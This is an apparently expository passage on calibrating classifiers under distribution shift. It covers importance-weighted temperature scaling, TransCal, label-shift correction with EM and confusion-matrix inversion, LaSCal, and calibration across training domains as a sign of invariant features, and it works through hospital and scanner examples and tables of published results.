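$$c\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^2\sqrt{\frac{B\ln(6B/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of labelled source examples, which must be large enough, and *c* is a constant. Without shift, *U*/*L* is 1. In the mild scanner example it is 9, so the bound is 81 times as large and it would take about 6,600 times as many labels to shrink it back. The actual loss of precision there was only 39%. The theorem is therefore more useful as proof that the error eventually vanishes than as a guide to how many labels one needs. For estimated weights, Gupta and colleagues prove only this eventual convergence, and only if the estimates approach the true weights for every input.

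### Trading correction for stability

Clipping large weights, or raising all weights to a power between 0 and 1, makes the weights less extreme. A power of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal, which ignores the shift. In the severe scanner example, taking square roots raises the effective sample size from 1.2% to 17%, but it also raises the weighted accuracy from 0.68 to 0.88, which removes most of the correction.

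According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power to raise the weights to depends on the severity of the shift, the accuracy of the estimated weights, the noise in the labels and other factors the user doesn't know. Clipping the weights also corrects only partly for the shift, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that it generally biases the estimate of the target loss. The survey of importance weighting describes a third option, relative weights, whose denominator is a mixture of the source and target densities, so no weight can exceed 2 when the mixture is equal.

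### The first weighted calibrators

Three papers from 2020 used these ideas to calibrate neural networks. Pampari and Ermon first tested their method with weights they knew to be correct. They picked two classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and mixed them in a ratio of 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target. Ordinary temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.124 on the target. Weighting reduced it to 0.030, close to the 0.027 they reached with target labels. They describe this as covariate shift, which is accurate only if each image clearly belongs to one class. They also computed the weights from the class labels, which a real user wouldn't have for the target, so the test shows what correct weights can achieve but leaves out the harder problem of getting them.

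Results with estimated weights were mixed. The Office-Home collection contains images of 65 kinds of object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs. Training on one style and testing on another gives 12 tasks. Pampari and Ermon weighted both temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs and so has more parameters than temperature scaling.

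| Average ECE over 12 Office-Home tasks | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on source labels, unweighted | 0.134 | 0.096 |
| Fitted on source labels, weighted | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| Fitted on target labels | 0.063 | 0.036 |

Weighting improved Platt scaling on 11 of the 12 tasks and left the other unchanged. It improved temperature scaling on only six, and the average got slightly worse. Without post-hoc calibration, the average was 0.103. Pampari and Ermon also added random noise to correct weights and found that enough noise made the weighted calibrator worse than no calibration. With very few labelled examples, weighting could do worse than ordinary source-fitted calibration.

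Park and colleagues start from an upper bound on the target calibration error. The argument runs as follows:

1. The calibration error is one component of the Brier score, so it can't exceed the Brier score on the target.
2. Under covariate shift, the target Brier score equals the source Brier score with the true weights.
3. Replacing the true weights with estimates adds an error, which is at most half the ordinary source Brier score plus half the mean squared error of the weights.
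4. If no true or estimated weight exceeds *U*, the mean squared error of the weights is at most 2(1 + *U*)⁴ times the domain classifier's excess squared error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible domain classifier.

The proof assumes that the squared error on one example is at most 1. With several classes it can reach 2, which changes a constant but not the argument. The factor (1 + *U*)⁴ matters more. It is 61 for the mild scanner shift and about 69 million for the severe one, so under the severe shift even a tiny flaw in the domain classifier makes the bound useless.

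The method fits the temperature by minimising the part of the bound that depends on it. Because of step 3, this part adds 1/2 to every weight. The scanner weights of 0.2 and 1.8 become 0.7 and 2.3, and the weighted accuracy is 0.72 instead of 0.68. The method therefore corrects somewhat too little, even with perfect weights.

To keep the weights small, Park and colleagues train an extra layer to produce features that still predict the label but make source and target hard to tell apart. They then freeze these features, train a new domain classifier on them and use the resulting weights to fit the temperature. As with dimension reduction, features that look alike in both domains may have lost information needed for the correction.

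The tests used handwritten digits, house numbers and office objects. From USPS to MNIST, both sets of handwritten digits, source-fitted temperature scaling left an ECE of 36.9%. Weighting alone reduced it to 7.7%, and the full method, which adds the new features, reduced it to 10.6%. From MNIST to photographs of house numbers, weighting alone raised ECE from 10.3% to 25.5%, whereas the full method lowered it to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points over ten runs on the same data. Most MNIST digits had weights close to zero, so the temperature depended on a few examples whose weights varied greatly between runs.

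### TransCal and the cost of adaptation

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, studied classifiers after domain adaptation, which trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, usually to make their features similar. On Office-Home and two other image collections, newer adaptation methods had higher target accuracy than a network trained on the source alone, but also higher ECE. For example, if adaptation raised accuracy from 50% to 60% and average confidence from 65% to 85%, overconfidence would grow from 15 to 25 percentage points.

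TransCal chooses the temperature that minimises a weighted ECE on held-out source data. It uses ECE rather than the Brier score because ECE measures calibration alone. However, the weighting identity applies to losses averaged over individual examples, and ECE takes the absolute gap between average confidence and average accuracy within each bin. Sampling noise can therefore bias the weighted ECE even if the weights are exact.

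TransCal raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1 and selects the power and temperature together, so the user has nothing to set. Flattening correct weights in this way adds bias, although Wang and colleagues describe it as reducing bias because smaller weights lower a bound like that of Park and colleagues. The lowest estimated error also doesn't necessarily identify the right power. In the scanner example, the estimated error is zero both for a power of 0 with a temperature of 1 and for a power of 1 with a temperature of 1.84, but only the second pair is right for the target.

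TransCal also uses control variates to reduce the variance of its error estimate. A control variate is a quantity measured on the same sample whose true mean is known. For example, true weights average 1. If the weights in a sample average 1.1, and samples with high average weights tend to give high error estimates, TransCal lowers its estimate to compensate. When the average weight and the error estimate have a correlation of 0.8, this removes 64% of the variance. TransCal makes one such correction with the weights and another with the classifier's accuracy on the source data.

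Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods on networks adapted with MDD. The table gives ECE in percent for the 12 Office-Home tasks, for a shift from ImageNet photographs to sketches, and for VisDA, a shift from computer-generated images to real ones.

| Calibration | Office-Home, average | ImageNet to sketches | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 19.7 | 30.5 |
| Temperature fitted on source | 18.3 | 14.7 | 29.1 |
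| Park and colleagues | 19.0 | 14.2 | 30.4 |
| TransCal | 13.7 | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| Temperature fitted on target labels | 6.0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

TransCal had the lowest error of the methods without target labels, but its error was still about twice that of a temperature fitted with target labels. The learned power seems to have been essential. On six of the Office-Home tasks, average ECE was 15.8% for the full method and 19.1% without the power, the same as for ordinary temperature scaling. TransCal could also do worse than simpler methods. For a network adapted from product pictures to clip art with another method, CDAN, ECE was 40.4% with TransCal and 32.9% with a source-fitted temperature.

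All these scores are out of date because they come from networks from 2020 or earlier, and later calibration methods have lower errors. The limits that Wang and colleagues list still apply to weighting in general. Weighting can fail if the domains remain far apart after adaptation, if either dataset is too small to estimate the weights, or if the class proportions change.

### Allowing for wrong weights

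Later work has tried to make weighting less dependent on bounded, accurately estimated density ratios. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes ratios that are either bounded or known exactly, and develops estimates for ratios that are neither. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) proposes a regression method designed to tolerate errors in the estimated ratio.

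Distributionally robust methods instead minimize the worst-case loss over a set of possible distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) set up a game in which an adversary chooses the target's label probabilities to maximize the classifier's loss. The adversary must match certain averages of the labelled source data, which leaves it more freedom where source examples are scarce. The classifier's best response is to divide its scores for each input by the importance weight *p<sub>t</sub>(x)*/*p<sub>s</sub>(x)*, which therefore acts as a separate temperature for each input.

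This can give old and new scanners different confidence. With the fixed scores from the scanner example, it would set confidence to 0.68 for old scanners, where accuracy is 0.65, and almost 1 for new ones, where accuracy is 0.95. But at a hospital with 90% new scanners, the weights swap, and the new scanners would get the low confidence even though their scans are classified more reliably. Wang, Liu and colleagues train the scores and the ratio together, which can offset some of this, but the rule still treats inputs that are unusual for the source as uncertain, even when the classifier gets them right.

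The robust method was tested on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs for the ImageNet classes. On the images that human annotators had least often matched to their class, ECE was 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.013 with the robust method. On other image collections, the robust method's predictions tended to be underconfident. Because training is joint, the learned ratios also may not match the true ones.

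Another approach is to assume a limit on how far the true weights lie from equal weights, then plan for the worst case within that limit. *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift* (2025) does this to choose a small training set, and the same reasoning applies to calibration. If a hospital knows only that between 10% and 90% of its scans come from new scanners, accuracy lies between 0.68 and 0.92. A confidence of 0.80 is then off by at most 0.12, while any other single value could be off by more. This bound is guaranteed only if the true share of new-scanner scans falls within the assumed range, which someone has to choose without target labels.

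## Correcting probabilities when only class proportions change

Label shift needs far fewer weights than covariate shift: one for each class instead of one for every possible input. By Bayes' rule, *p(y|x)* = *p(x|y)p(y)*/*p(x)*. Label shift leaves *p(x|y)* unchanged, so multiplying each class's source probability by *w(y)* = *p<sub>t</sub>(y)*/*p<sub>s</sub>(y)* replaces the old class frequency with the new one, and rescaling the results to sum to one takes care of *p(x)*:

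$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,p_s(y\mid x)}{\sum_k w(k)\,p_s(k\mid x)}$$

Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half the patients were ill, and it gives an 80% probability of illness to a patient at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for illness and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for health. The corrected probability of illness is 0.2 × 0.8/(0.2 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.2) = 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31, so the patient is more likely healthy than ill.

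Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, takes the correction formula from a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker and notes that a special case for logistic regression was known by 1979. The formula is popular in credit risk, where banks often have an estimate of the new default rate before they know which borrowers will default.

The correction works if the classifier is calibrated on the source, even if its scores don't match each patient's true probability. The classifier computes its score from the input, so the distribution of scores within each class also stays the same under label shift, and the derivation works with the score in place of *x*. With more than two classes, the classifier needs full calibration because the denominator uses the whole list of probabilities.

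Temperature scaling can't make this correction. In the example, the formula divides every patient's odds of illness by 9, so a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.1. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged at every temperature.

### Estimating the new proportions

Without target labels, we usually have to estimate the class proportions. Suppose the classifier outputs only 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated on the source. It then outputs 0.8 for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. At the new hospital, it outputs 0.8 for 26% of patients.

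One standard method inverts the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. Suppose the classifier predicts illness for 80% of ill patients, 20% of healthy patients, and 26% of all target patients. If a share *π* of target patients is ill, then 0.8*π* + 0.2(1 − *π*) = 0.26, so *π* is 0.10. Counting the predictions of illness would give 26%, and averaging the reported probabilities would give 36%. With several classes, the method solves *Cw* = *u* for the weights *w*, where each entry of *C* is the share of source examples with a given predicted and true class, and *u* lists how often the classifier predicts each class in the target. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) reports that Forman proposed the two-class version in 2008 and that machine-learning researchers rediscovered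 it ten years later as black-box shift estimation.

This method works even if the classifier is miscalibrated, because the source labels show how often it is wrong. The estimate becomes unstable when the classifier barely separates the classes. If the classifier predicted illness for 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, an error of 2 percentage points in the share of positive predictions would change the estimated prevalence by 20 points. A regularised version called RLLS reduces this instability.

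The other standard method is expectation maximisation, or EM, which Saerens and his co-authors introduced for this purpose:

1. Start with the source proportions.
2. Correct every target prediction with the formula above, using the current proportions.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

In the example, the estimated share of ill patients goes from 50% to 36%, 27% and 22%, and eventually settles at 10%.

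EM treats the reported probabilities as correct measures of the evidence for each class, so it needs a classifier that is calibrated on the source. Suppose an overconfident classifier reports 0.9 and 0.1 for the same patients instead of 0.8 and 0.2. EM then estimates a prevalence of 20%, however many patients there are, and corrects 0.9 to 0.69, although only 31% of the patients with that score are ill. Inverting the confusion matrix still gives the correct prevalence of 10%, but applying the right weights to 0.9 gives 0.5 instead of 0.31, because the correction itself also needs a calibrated classifier.

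Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that the theory of EM assumes full calibration, which is itself hard to guarantee. In practice, people first calibrate approximately on source labels. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, used temperature scaling with an added offset for each class, and EM then estimated the proportions better than confusion-matrix methods did. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, gives theoretical support for the robustness that such maximum-likelihood estimates have shown in experiments. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, avoid the calibration step by solving linear equations for the weights.

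### Guarantees for the corrected probabilities

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a bound for binned predictions. They bin the scores as Gupta and colleagues did for covariate shift, but apply the label-shift correction to the class frequencies measured in each bin on the source. Let *κ* be the largest class weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. In every bin, the error of the corrected frequencies, summed over classes, is at most

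$$2\kappa\cdot(\text{error of the source frequencies})+\frac{2\cdot(\text{largest error in a weight})}{\text{smallest nonzero weight}}$$

Both terms shrink as the data grow if the weight estimates converge to the true weights. In the hospital example, *κ* is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so under the bound source errors can grow up to 18-fold. The actual growth is largest for patients whose predicted probability of illness is close to 1. If the source frequency is 0.80 and the estimate is 0.81, the corrected value is 0.32 instead of 0.31. If the source frequency is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.98, the corrected value is 0.84 instead of 0.92.

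Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran a simulation in which the share of positives rose from 50% to 80%. Uncorrected binning was clearly miscalibrated on the target. The correction made calibration nearly perfect, and estimated weights worked almost as well as true ones.

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) shows that the best recalibration for the target applies the best recalibration for the source, then the label-shift correction. The squared error of the result is the sum of its remaining calibration error and the resolution lost by grouping predictions into bins. More bins preserve more resolution but leave fewer examples in each. With *n* labelled examples, the bound on this error is lowest when the number of bins grows like *n*<sup>1/3</sup>, and the error then falls like *n*<sup>−2/3</sup>.

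Under label shift, the error of the two-step method falls like

$$n_s^{-2/3}+n_t^{-1}$$

where *n<sub>s</sub>* and *n<sub>t</sub>* are the numbers of source and target examples. If source labels are plentiful, reaching an error of 0.0001 takes on the order of 10,000 target examples, against 1,000,000 for recalibrating directly on target labels, ignoring constants. Sun and colleagues use the target labels only to count the classes, and they state that methods using unlabelled target data achieve the same rate.

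One simulation lowered the share of positives from 50% to 10%, using 1,000 labelled source examples and 100 labelled target examples. The original classifier was very underconfident.

| Method | Calibration error (squared) | Lost resolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration on source only | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Label-shift correction only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Recalibration on target labels | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
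| Source recalibration, then correction | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

Neither step worked well alone. Recalibrating on the 100 target labels gave fairly good calibration but lost much of the classifier's ability to separate cases, because so few labels are enough for only a few bins.

### Estimating the calibration error without labels

The class weights can also show how miscalibrated a classifier is on the target. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, estimate how often class *c* occurs among target examples whose score for that class falls in a bin *b*:

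$$\frac{w(c)\times(\text{share of source examples that belong to } c \text{ and fall in } b)}{\text{share of target examples that fall in } b}$$

The numerator is the share of target examples that belong to class *c* and fall in the bin. Under label shift, it follows from the source labels and the weight. The denominator comes directly from the unlabelled target data. In the hospital example, 40% of source patients are ill and have a score of 0.8, so the estimated frequency of illness at that score is 0.2 × 0.40/0.26 = 0.31. At a score of 0.2, it is 0.2 × 0.10/0.74 = 0.03. These frequencies differ from the reported 0.8 and 0.2 by an average of 0.26 across target patients.

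Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimator on Amazon reviews, where the classes are star ratings, and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They resampled the target data so that every class was equally common. For a RoBERTa language model on the reviews, class-wise calibration error (multiplied by 100) rose from 0.92 on the source to 2.27 on the target, and the estimate was 2.02. For a vision transformer on iWildCam, the error rose from 0.75 to 1.08, but the estimate was 1.38, too high by nearly as much as the shift had raised the error. Estimates were least accurate with 1,000 examples or with very rare classes, and fewer than 20 source examples per class made the weights unreliable.

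Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024) turned the estimator into a calibration method, LaSCal, which chooses the temperature with the lowest estimated calibration error on the target data. The table shows calibration error summed over classes and multiplied by 100, averaged over four networks per dataset. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so values are comparable only within a column. Classes were balanced in all target data, while in the CIFAR source data the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest.

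| Calibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Amazon | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on source | 4.9 | 28.5 | 6.1 | 17.3 |
| TransCal | 6.5 | 56.4 | 10.2 | 14.7 |
| EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.4 | 26.4 | 3.1 | 19.3 |
| LaSCal | 4.6 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 14.7 |

LaSCal beat source-fitted temperature scaling on every dataset, but EM was slightly better than LaSCal on CIFAR-10 and the reviews. TransCal, which assumes covariate shift, did as well on iWildCam but badly on the other datasets.

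LaSCal's large advantage on CIFAR-100 should be treated with caution. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that its temperature was much higher than in related methods and suspected that the optimisation was responsible. A very high temperature pushes every probability towards 1/100, which is perfectly calibrated class by class on this balanced target but useless. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reducing resolution.

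A single temperature also can't reproduce the Bayes correction. In the hospital example, the temperature with the lowest squared calibration error is exactly 1, so LaSCal would leave the 0.8 confidence unchanged. That confidence matches the overall accuracy, which is still 80%, but 31% of the predictions of illness are correct, compared with 97% of the predictions of health. The Bayes correction would change every prediction of illness here to one of health, which LaSCal can't do because it never changes the predicted class.

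### Streams and incremental updates

Class proportions may keep changing while a classifier is in use, as they do during an epidemic. The estimate must then come from recent cases, which may be few. In the hospital example, inverting the confusion matrix on 100 patients gives a prevalence of 10% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 patients the standard error falls to 0.7 points, but the prevalence may change while those cases are being collected. *ASAP* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for methods that update the model continuously, where a low learning rate adapts too slowly and a high one makes the model unstable. Its method adjusts the rate as the data shift.

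Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, use a calibrated auxiliary classifier to estimate the class proportions from the unlabelled stream. The original classifier then uses these estimates to correct its predictions. They split the adapted classifier's error into a part that vanishes over time and a part that depends on how well the auxiliary classifier is calibrated. The second part can remain however much data arrives, as with the overconfident classifier above, for which EM settles at 20% with any number of patients. Finer calibration leaves fewer labelled examples for estimating each frequency, so their calibration method is designed to balance finer distinctions against having enough examples for each.

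EM averages all the probabilities, so it depends on their being accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, which uses only the top-ranked class of each prediction. LEIP first counts the predicted classes among the most confident target examples. It then takes the rest from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the class proportions counted so far, and adds the resulting class to the count. Last, it corrects all predictions using the final proportions and counts the classes again.

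LEIP estimated class proportions better than EM on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, across several calibration methods and degrees of shift. It has a weaker calibration requirement but needs higher accuracy, because it assumes that nearly all confident predictions are correct. In the hospital example, where one prediction in five is wrong and all have the same confidence, LEIP would estimate a prevalence of 26% instead of 10%.

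### When inputs within a class also change

Label shift is most plausible when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that it makes little sense for weather forecasting, where today's atmospheric conditions (the input) cause tomorrow's rain (the class). The assumption can fail even for diseases, for example when a new scanner changes how healthy tissue looks.

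Suppose half the patients are ill at both hospitals, but the new scanner makes the classifier report 0.8 for 40% of healthy patients instead of 20%. It still reports 0.8 for 80% of ill patients, so it now reports 0.8 for 60% of all patients. Inverting the old confusion matrix gives an estimated prevalence of (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 67%, and the correction raises 0.8 to 0.89. Only 67% of the patients who received 0.8 are ill, so the correction moves the probability further from the true frequency. It also raises 0.2 to 0.33, when the true frequency is 0.25.

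Unlabelled data can sometimes expose such a failure. Under label shift, the distribution of target scores must be a mixture of the source distributions for each class, so label shift is ruled out if no mixture fits. Tasche gives a related check based on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Under label shift, the target AUC implied by the corrected probabilities and target scores must equal the source AUC. Passing this check does little to confirm label shift, however. In the new-scanner example, both AUCs are 0.8 because a mixture with 67% ill patients fits the target scores perfectly.

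Knowing the true prevalence isn't enough to determine the correction. In the original example, with 10% ill, multiplying every probability by 0.28 would turn 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.22 and 0.06, while the label-shift formula gives 0.31 and 0.03, yet both sets of probabilities average 10%. Tasche also considers factorizable joint shift, a broader assumption that combines a weight for the input with a weight for the class. Its formula adds one constant, chosen so that the corrected probabilities average to the known prevalence. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a changed default rate as only one possible cause of miscalibration and uses the observed rate to test that explanation, which requires outcomes from the target.

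Real cohorts can violate the assumption simply by using different labelling standards. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a classifier on a cohort with six tumour subtypes and applied it to two cohorts whose labelling standard has only five. Tumours that the source would have labelled claudin-low, the sixth subtype, carry other labels in the targets, so the inputs within those classes differ too. EM estimated that 7.5% and 7.2% of the target tumours were claudin-low, even though neither cohort uses that label. Two detectors built to find the missing class from unlabelled data also failed.

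EM helped once Liu and colleagues had excluded claudin-low by hand. On the larger cohort (987 patients), the Brier score fell from 0.376 to 0.291 with the exclusion alone and to 0.275 when EM was added. On the smaller cohort, it fell from 0.492 to 0.427 with the exclusion and to 0.378 with EM. Most of the gain on the larger cohort came from knowing the labelling standard, which is in the cohort's documentation rather than its unlabelled data.

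LaSCal assumes that only class proportions change, but it can still help when the inputs change too. Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on photographs from new camera locations and reviews by new users, after also changing the class proportions. For all eight networks, it had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling fitted on source data. It also did at least as well as HeadToTail, a method designed for inputs and class proportions that change together.

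## Calibration in every training domain as a sign of stable features

Importance weighting and the label-shift correction need unlabelled data from the target. A developer with labelled data from five hospitals and nothing from the sixth can use neither, but can check which features relate to the label in the same way at all five. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose doing this by checking whether the classifier is calibrated at every hospital. In their example, a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. Of these patients, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. The features behind the score are evidently stronger evidence of illness at the second hospital, so we have little reason to trust the score at a third.

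If each hospital supplies equally many patients with this score, 90% of the pooled patients are ill and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. The difference between hospitals appears only when one measures calibration at each hospital separately.

### Calibration and invariance

Let *f(X)* be the probability that a two-class classifier gives to the positive class, *Y* the label (1 or 0) and *E* the domain. Wald and colleagues call the classifier invariant if each score *s* goes with the same frequency of positives in all training domains *i* and *j* where it occurs:

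$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=s,\,E=i]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=s,\,E=j]$$

Calibration in every domain asks for more, because the shared frequency must also equal *s*. Their Lemma 1 shows that post-hoc calibration can close this gap:

1. If the classifier is calibrated in every domain, both sides equal *s*, so it is invariant.
2. If it is invariant, replace each score with the frequency of positives at that score. The frequency is the same in all domains, so a single replacement calibrates the classifier in all of them.
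3. The replacement can't worsen the Brier score in any domain, because the true frequency is the constant prediction with the lowest mean squared error.

Suppose that at both hospitals, 80% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill. Changing the score to 0.8 then calibrates it at both and lowers the Brier score for these patients by 0.1² = 0.01. If instead 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other, no single score is calibrated at both. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) makes the same distinction with a classifier that is overconfident by 0.1 in every domain, which makes it invariant but not calibrated.

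A calibrator fitted on the first five hospitals will also work at the sixth if the invariance extends there, so the theory has to establish when it does.

### What may differ between domains

Wald and colleagues answer this with assumptions about cause and effect. Their example is predicting lung cancer. Smoking causes the disease, and infections visible on a chest X-ray are among its effects. Technicians may also mark some patients' X-rays, which makes the marks informative about the disease. Hospitals may differ in how many patients smoke and how technicians mark images, but the effect of smoking on cancer and the appearance of cancer on an X-ray must be the same everywhere. Under these assumptions, the marks are the spurious features.

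Two further assumptions are that no relevant variable is hidden and that the hospital does not directly influence the label. Together, they imply that for patients with the same smoking history and the same signs of disease, knowing the hospital gives no further information about cancer. Unrecorded asbestos exposure could break the first assumption, since smokers near a shipyard would have more cancer than equally heavy smokers elsewhere. If the label is death within a month, a hospital that introduces an effective new drug breaks the second assumption.

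The second assumption also excludes label shift that the recorded causes don't explain. In the earlier hospital example, 80% of patients who scored 0.8 were ill at the hospital where half of all patients were ill, but only 31% were ill at the hospital where a tenth were. If the two hospitals were training domains, the score would fail the test even though illness produces the same symptoms at both. Failing the test is therefore evidence of spurious features only if differences in prevalence have been ruled out or the classifier's inputs explain them.

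### Linear classifiers on bell-shaped data

Theorem 1 turns the idea into a guarantee for a simple family of domains, all with the same share of positives. Within each class, the features are normally distributed. The stable features have the same distribution in every domain, while the spurious features can have any means, variances and correlations. The classifier adds up the features with fixed weights and converts this raw score to a probability.

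In domain *i*, the raw scores of positive and negative cases also follow two bell curves. Let their means be *m<sub>i</sub>* and −*m<sub>i</sub>*, their common variance *v<sub>i</sub>*, and the share of positives *η*. The odds of a positive label at raw score *s* are then

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)}{P(Y=0\mid s)}=\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{2m_i}{v_i}\,s$$

A classifier that is calibrated in every domain must therefore have the same ratio *m<sub>i</sub>*/*v<sub>i</sub>* in every domain. Suppose half the patients are ill and the classifier adds one stable feature and one spurious feature with equal weights. The stable feature averages 1 for the ill and −1 for the healthy, with variance 1. The spurious feature, independent of it within each class, behaves as follows:

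| Hospital | Spurious mean among the ill | Spurious variance | Ratio *m*/*v* | Share ill at raw score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5/1.5 = 1 | 0.88 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.73 |

Data from hospitals A and B expose the spurious feature, because no single probability is correct for a raw score of 1 at both. Data from A and C don't expose it, because the feature is a weaker but less noisy signal at C, which makes a given value equally good evidence of illness at both hospitals. The classifier therefore passes the test on A and C but fails at D, where it gives a probability of 0.88 to patients of whom only 73% are ill.

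With *d* spurious features, the theorem requires more than 2*d* training domains in "general position". The proof runs roughly like this:

1. Rescale the weights so that the shared ratio is 1, which makes *m<sub>i</sub>* equal to *v<sub>i</sub>* in every domain.
2. Separate the stable and spurious parts. The stable features contribute the same amount in every domain, so the spurious weights *u* must satisfy $u^\top\Sigma_i u-\mu_i^\top u=c$ in each of them. Here *μ<sub>i</sub>* and *Σ<sub>i</sub>* are the means and covariances of the spurious features, and *c* is one unknown constant.
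3. Each domain thus adds an equation, but the unknowns remain the *d* weights and *c*.
4. General position means that, for any nonzero *u*, the vectors (*Σ<sub>i</sub>u* − *μ<sub>i</sub>*, 1) span all *d* + 1 dimensions. The equations would make the nonzero vector (*u*, −*c*) perpendicular to all of them, which is impossible. So *u* is zero.

Sets of domains outside general position have measure zero, so drawing domains at random from a continuous range would practically never produce one. Once the spurious weights are zero, the score uses only features whose relation to the label is fixed, and calibration carries over to every domain in the family, including those where the spurious features' correlation with the label is reversed. A classifier with any weight on the spurious features can have an arbitrarily high loss in such a domain.

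The required number of domains is a serious obstacle. Excluding ten spurious features generally requires 21 domains. If the noise in the spurious features is independent and equally strong for all of them within each domain, *d* + 2 domains suffice, or 12 for ten features. The developer with five hospitals can exclude two spurious features in general and three in this special case, but an X-ray classifier could rely on far more.

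Theorem 2 allows the causes to change in frequency as well. It is about predicting a number, such as blood pressure, which keeps the algebra tractable. The outcome is a fixed weighted sum of the causes plus noise, and each spurious feature is the outcome times a factor that depends on the domain, plus noise. Calibration here means that the model's stated mean and variance of the outcome are correct. Except in degenerate cases, a linear model that is calibrated in every domain must ignore the spurious features and give every cause its true weight, provided that the number of domains exceeds both the number of causes plus two and the number of spurious features. For example, ten causes and five spurious features require 13 domains.

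In each domain, the average outcome plotted against the prediction is a straight line. Calibration fixes the line's slope and intercept, and the variance gives another equation. The theorem also requires the average outcome to differ between at least two domains, which rules out a model that always predicts the same number, because one number can't match two different averages. Theorem 1 has no such condition, and a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when half the cases in every domain are positive.

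### An example with two features

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a problem small enough to check every possible classifier. It is a simplified form of Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in red or green. The two classes are the digits 0–4 and 5–9, each half of the data. The classifier gets two clues, shape and colour. Shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in both training domains, while colour does so 90% of the time in domain 1 and 80% in domain 2. Within each class, errors in the two clues are independent.

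| What the classifier relies on | Right in domain 1 | Right in domain 2 | Right if the colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Shape and colour, when they agree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Colour, when shape and colour disagree | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Shape alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data relies on colour, because colour is the better clue in both domains. With squared loss, it assigns a probability of 0.94 to the class indicated by both clues when they agree, and 0.65 to the colour's class when they don't. These probabilities are correct on average over the two domains but wrong in each. In the domain shown in the last column, the classifier's predictions are wrong 90% of the time and its Brier score is 0.49, compared with 0.19 for the classifier that uses shape alone.

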